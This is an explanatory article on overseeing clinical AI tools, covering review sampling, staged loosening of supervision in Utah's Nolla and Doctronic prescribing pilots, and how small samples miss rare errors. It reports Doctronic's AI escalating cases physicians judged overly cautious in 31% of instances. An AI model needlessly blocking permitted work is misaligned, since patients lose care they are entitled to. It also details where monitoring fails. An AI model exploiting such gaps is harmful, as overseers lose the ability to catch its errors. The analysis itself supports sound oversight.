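Reviewing only the rejected recommendations, which seem the most suspicious, would be even more misleading. Clinicians were right in 54 of 100 rejections at launch and 60 of 100 six months later. A committee that saw only these cases would conclude that clinicians' judgement had improved slightly.

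The hospital has to review accepted advice to detect the problem. Suppose reviewers check a random 50 accepted recommendations each month and investigate if five or more are wrong. At launch, this would raise a false alarm about once every 70 months. Six months later, each monthly check would have about a 90% chance of catching the deterioration.

### What to record and review

For each eligible patient, the software should store the model version, the alert threshold, the data the model received and its output, including low scores and advice nobody opened. It should also store who saw the advice, how long they had been on shift and what they did, with separate entries for following part of the advice and for not responding. For an LLM, the hospital needs the full question and answer.

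Each month, reviewers can then examine three random samples:

- **Accepted advice**, to find over-reliance.
- **Rejected advice**, to find under-reliance and learn from clinicians who noticed an error.
- **Patients for whom the tool gave no advice or warning**, to find those it missed.

Reviewers should decide what the right decision was before they see the tool's advice or what the clinician decided. They also need to know the patient's outcome, so some reviews will have to wait for it.

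If equal numbers of accepted and rejected recommendations are sampled, the results must be weighted by how many recommendations clinicians accepted and rejected in total to estimate overall accuracy. Suppose clinicians accepted 900 recommendations and rejected 100, and that 42 of 50 sampled accepted recommendations and 20 of 50 sampled rejected ones were right. The estimated accuracy is (0.84 × 900 + 0.40 × 100) / 1,000, or about 80%. Combining the samples without weighting would give an incorrect estimate of 62%.

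Random sampling is an inefficient way to find missed patients. If 1% of unflagged patients have the condition, a sample of 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time. Reviewers can find more by starting with patients who were eventually diagnosed and checking what the tool showed for each. They still need a small random sample, because patients whom both the tool and the clinicians missed won't be among those diagnosed.

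At ten minutes a chart, reviewing 150 charts takes 25 hours a month. A small hospital could review fewer and combine several months of results, but it would then take longer to notice a problem. In a busy network, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated 1,469 patient visits, or 1.9% of consultations over three months.

The hospital should decide in advance what it will do when something changes, because it's easy to explain away a bad month afterwards.

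| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version or alert threshold | Rerun past cases before switching, tell staff where errors have moved, and review more cases for the first few months |
| New patient group, laboratory method or record template | Check the data feed and validate the tool again on the affected patients |
| Sudden rise or fall in the share of patients flagged | Look for missing or misread data first, then for a real change in the patients |
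| More errors among accepted advice than the agreed limit | Restrict or suspend the tool for the affected patients until someone finds the cause |
| Clinicians accept more wrong advice although the tool's accuracy is unchanged | Show them recent errors and run a simulation with wrong advice |
| Use falls in one team or late in shifts | Ask the team why, and check whether the unopened advice would have helped |
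| Serious harm in which the advice may have played a part | Switch the tool off while an independent reviewer investigates |

A tool can also keep ranking patients well while its predicted risks become inaccurate. Saleem and colleagues describe a model by Lupei and colleagues that had an AUROC of 0.87 on later patients and 0.85 in real-time use at 12 hospitals, but had calibration problems. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC could miss these problems, and a clinician who treats patients above a 20% predicted risk would treat too many or too few.

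### Loosening oversight in stages

Checking every recommendation forever would use up much of the time an AI tool saves. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose that an AI should gain more authority as evidence accumulates. At the first level, it only flags possible problems. At the second, it makes recommendations, and people review all of them. At the third, it may act on its own in a few defined situations under continued supervision. They also want extra checks on findings where an error would do the most harm. They have not tested this framework on patients.

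Utah began a real example in October 2026. The company Nolla Health has the state's permission to let an AI issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
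| 1 (at least four weeks) | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval.

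These numbers are large enough to expose a tool that often makes mistakes. They say much less about rare ones.

| If a serious error affects | Chance of at least one in the first 100 patients | Chance of at least one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* patients has an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. That upper limit is 3% after 100 patients without a serious event and 0.6% after 500. This assumes that physicians recognise every serious error, which they may not do when they review a case from photographs and a questionnaire.

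The target of 95% agreement in the first 100 cases is also imprecise. If physicians' true rate of agreement with the AI were 92%, the AI would have about an 18% chance of meeting the target. The agreement rate would be more informative if physicians sometimes wrote their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

Suppose the AI issues 10,000 prescriptions in the third stage, and ten are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Reviewing every side effect will catch some of these errors, and the weekly patient check-ins may catch others. The errors most likely to be missed are those that cause no obvious reaction, such as when the AI treats a rash as acne but it has another cause, and the patient gives up on the app. Following up with patients who stop responding would probably find more of these errors than a larger random sample.

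In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says the company also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If someone knew the right answer for each case, a test that large can reveal much rarer mistakes than the first 500 patients can, though it can't show how often real patients will take a blurred photograph or forget to mention a drug. Acne is also a sensible place to start, since the AI prescribes only treatments applied to the skin and refers other patients to clinicians. Serious errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be more worrying for blood thinners, and the same 500 patients would be much too few.

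### What counts as agreement

In an earlier Utah pilot, the agreement rate depended on how it was counted. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has handled requests to renew about 190 common medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. Under a rule like Nolla's, the AI would pass only if the company used the 97% figure.

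Asking a second physician only about disagreements can only raise the figure. A fair check would also include a sample of the cases that the first physician had approved. But Fierce Healthcare notes that the second physician usually thought the extra information unnecessary, so 91% may be too low.

The AI was also more cautious than the physicians. They judged the escalation overly cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it sent them, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This could help patients who need their medicines. But it would be a model update, so the earlier agreement rate would no longer describe the AI in use. The additional renewals would also be ones that the old version would have escalated as doubtful.

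In a letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to work independently. It wanted independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors or treats underserved groups differently. The College represents doctors whose work the AI could take over, but its demand is fair, because a physician who reviews only the information the AI gathered may agree with the renewal and never learn about a new symptom.

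Experience is also accumulating slowly. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests between January and September. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Even if its physicians would have noticed any that occurred, fewer than 600 completed renewals can't rule out a rate of 1 in 200. Physicians are meant to check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the patient gets the prescription, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Counting each group separately is better than one total, because the AI's good record with blood pressure tablets would be weak evidence that it is safe with antidepressants.

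Both companies supply much of the evidence that others will use to decide how closely to supervise them. Utah's director of AI policy told KSL that Nolla sends monthly reports on its number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to monitor and reduce risks, and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement also allows Nolla to share data with outside auditors whom the state has vetted. Findings from an auditor who chose the sample and judged the cases would be more convincing than a company's own agreement rate.

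A hospital that loosens oversight in stages also needs rules for tightening it again. It could return to checking every case after a serious error, a model update or an extension to new patient groups. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, the hospital needs to review about 3,000 consecutive cases without finding one. If the vendor updates the model after 2,000 cases, the hospital has to restart the count unless it has shown that the new version behaves the same way.
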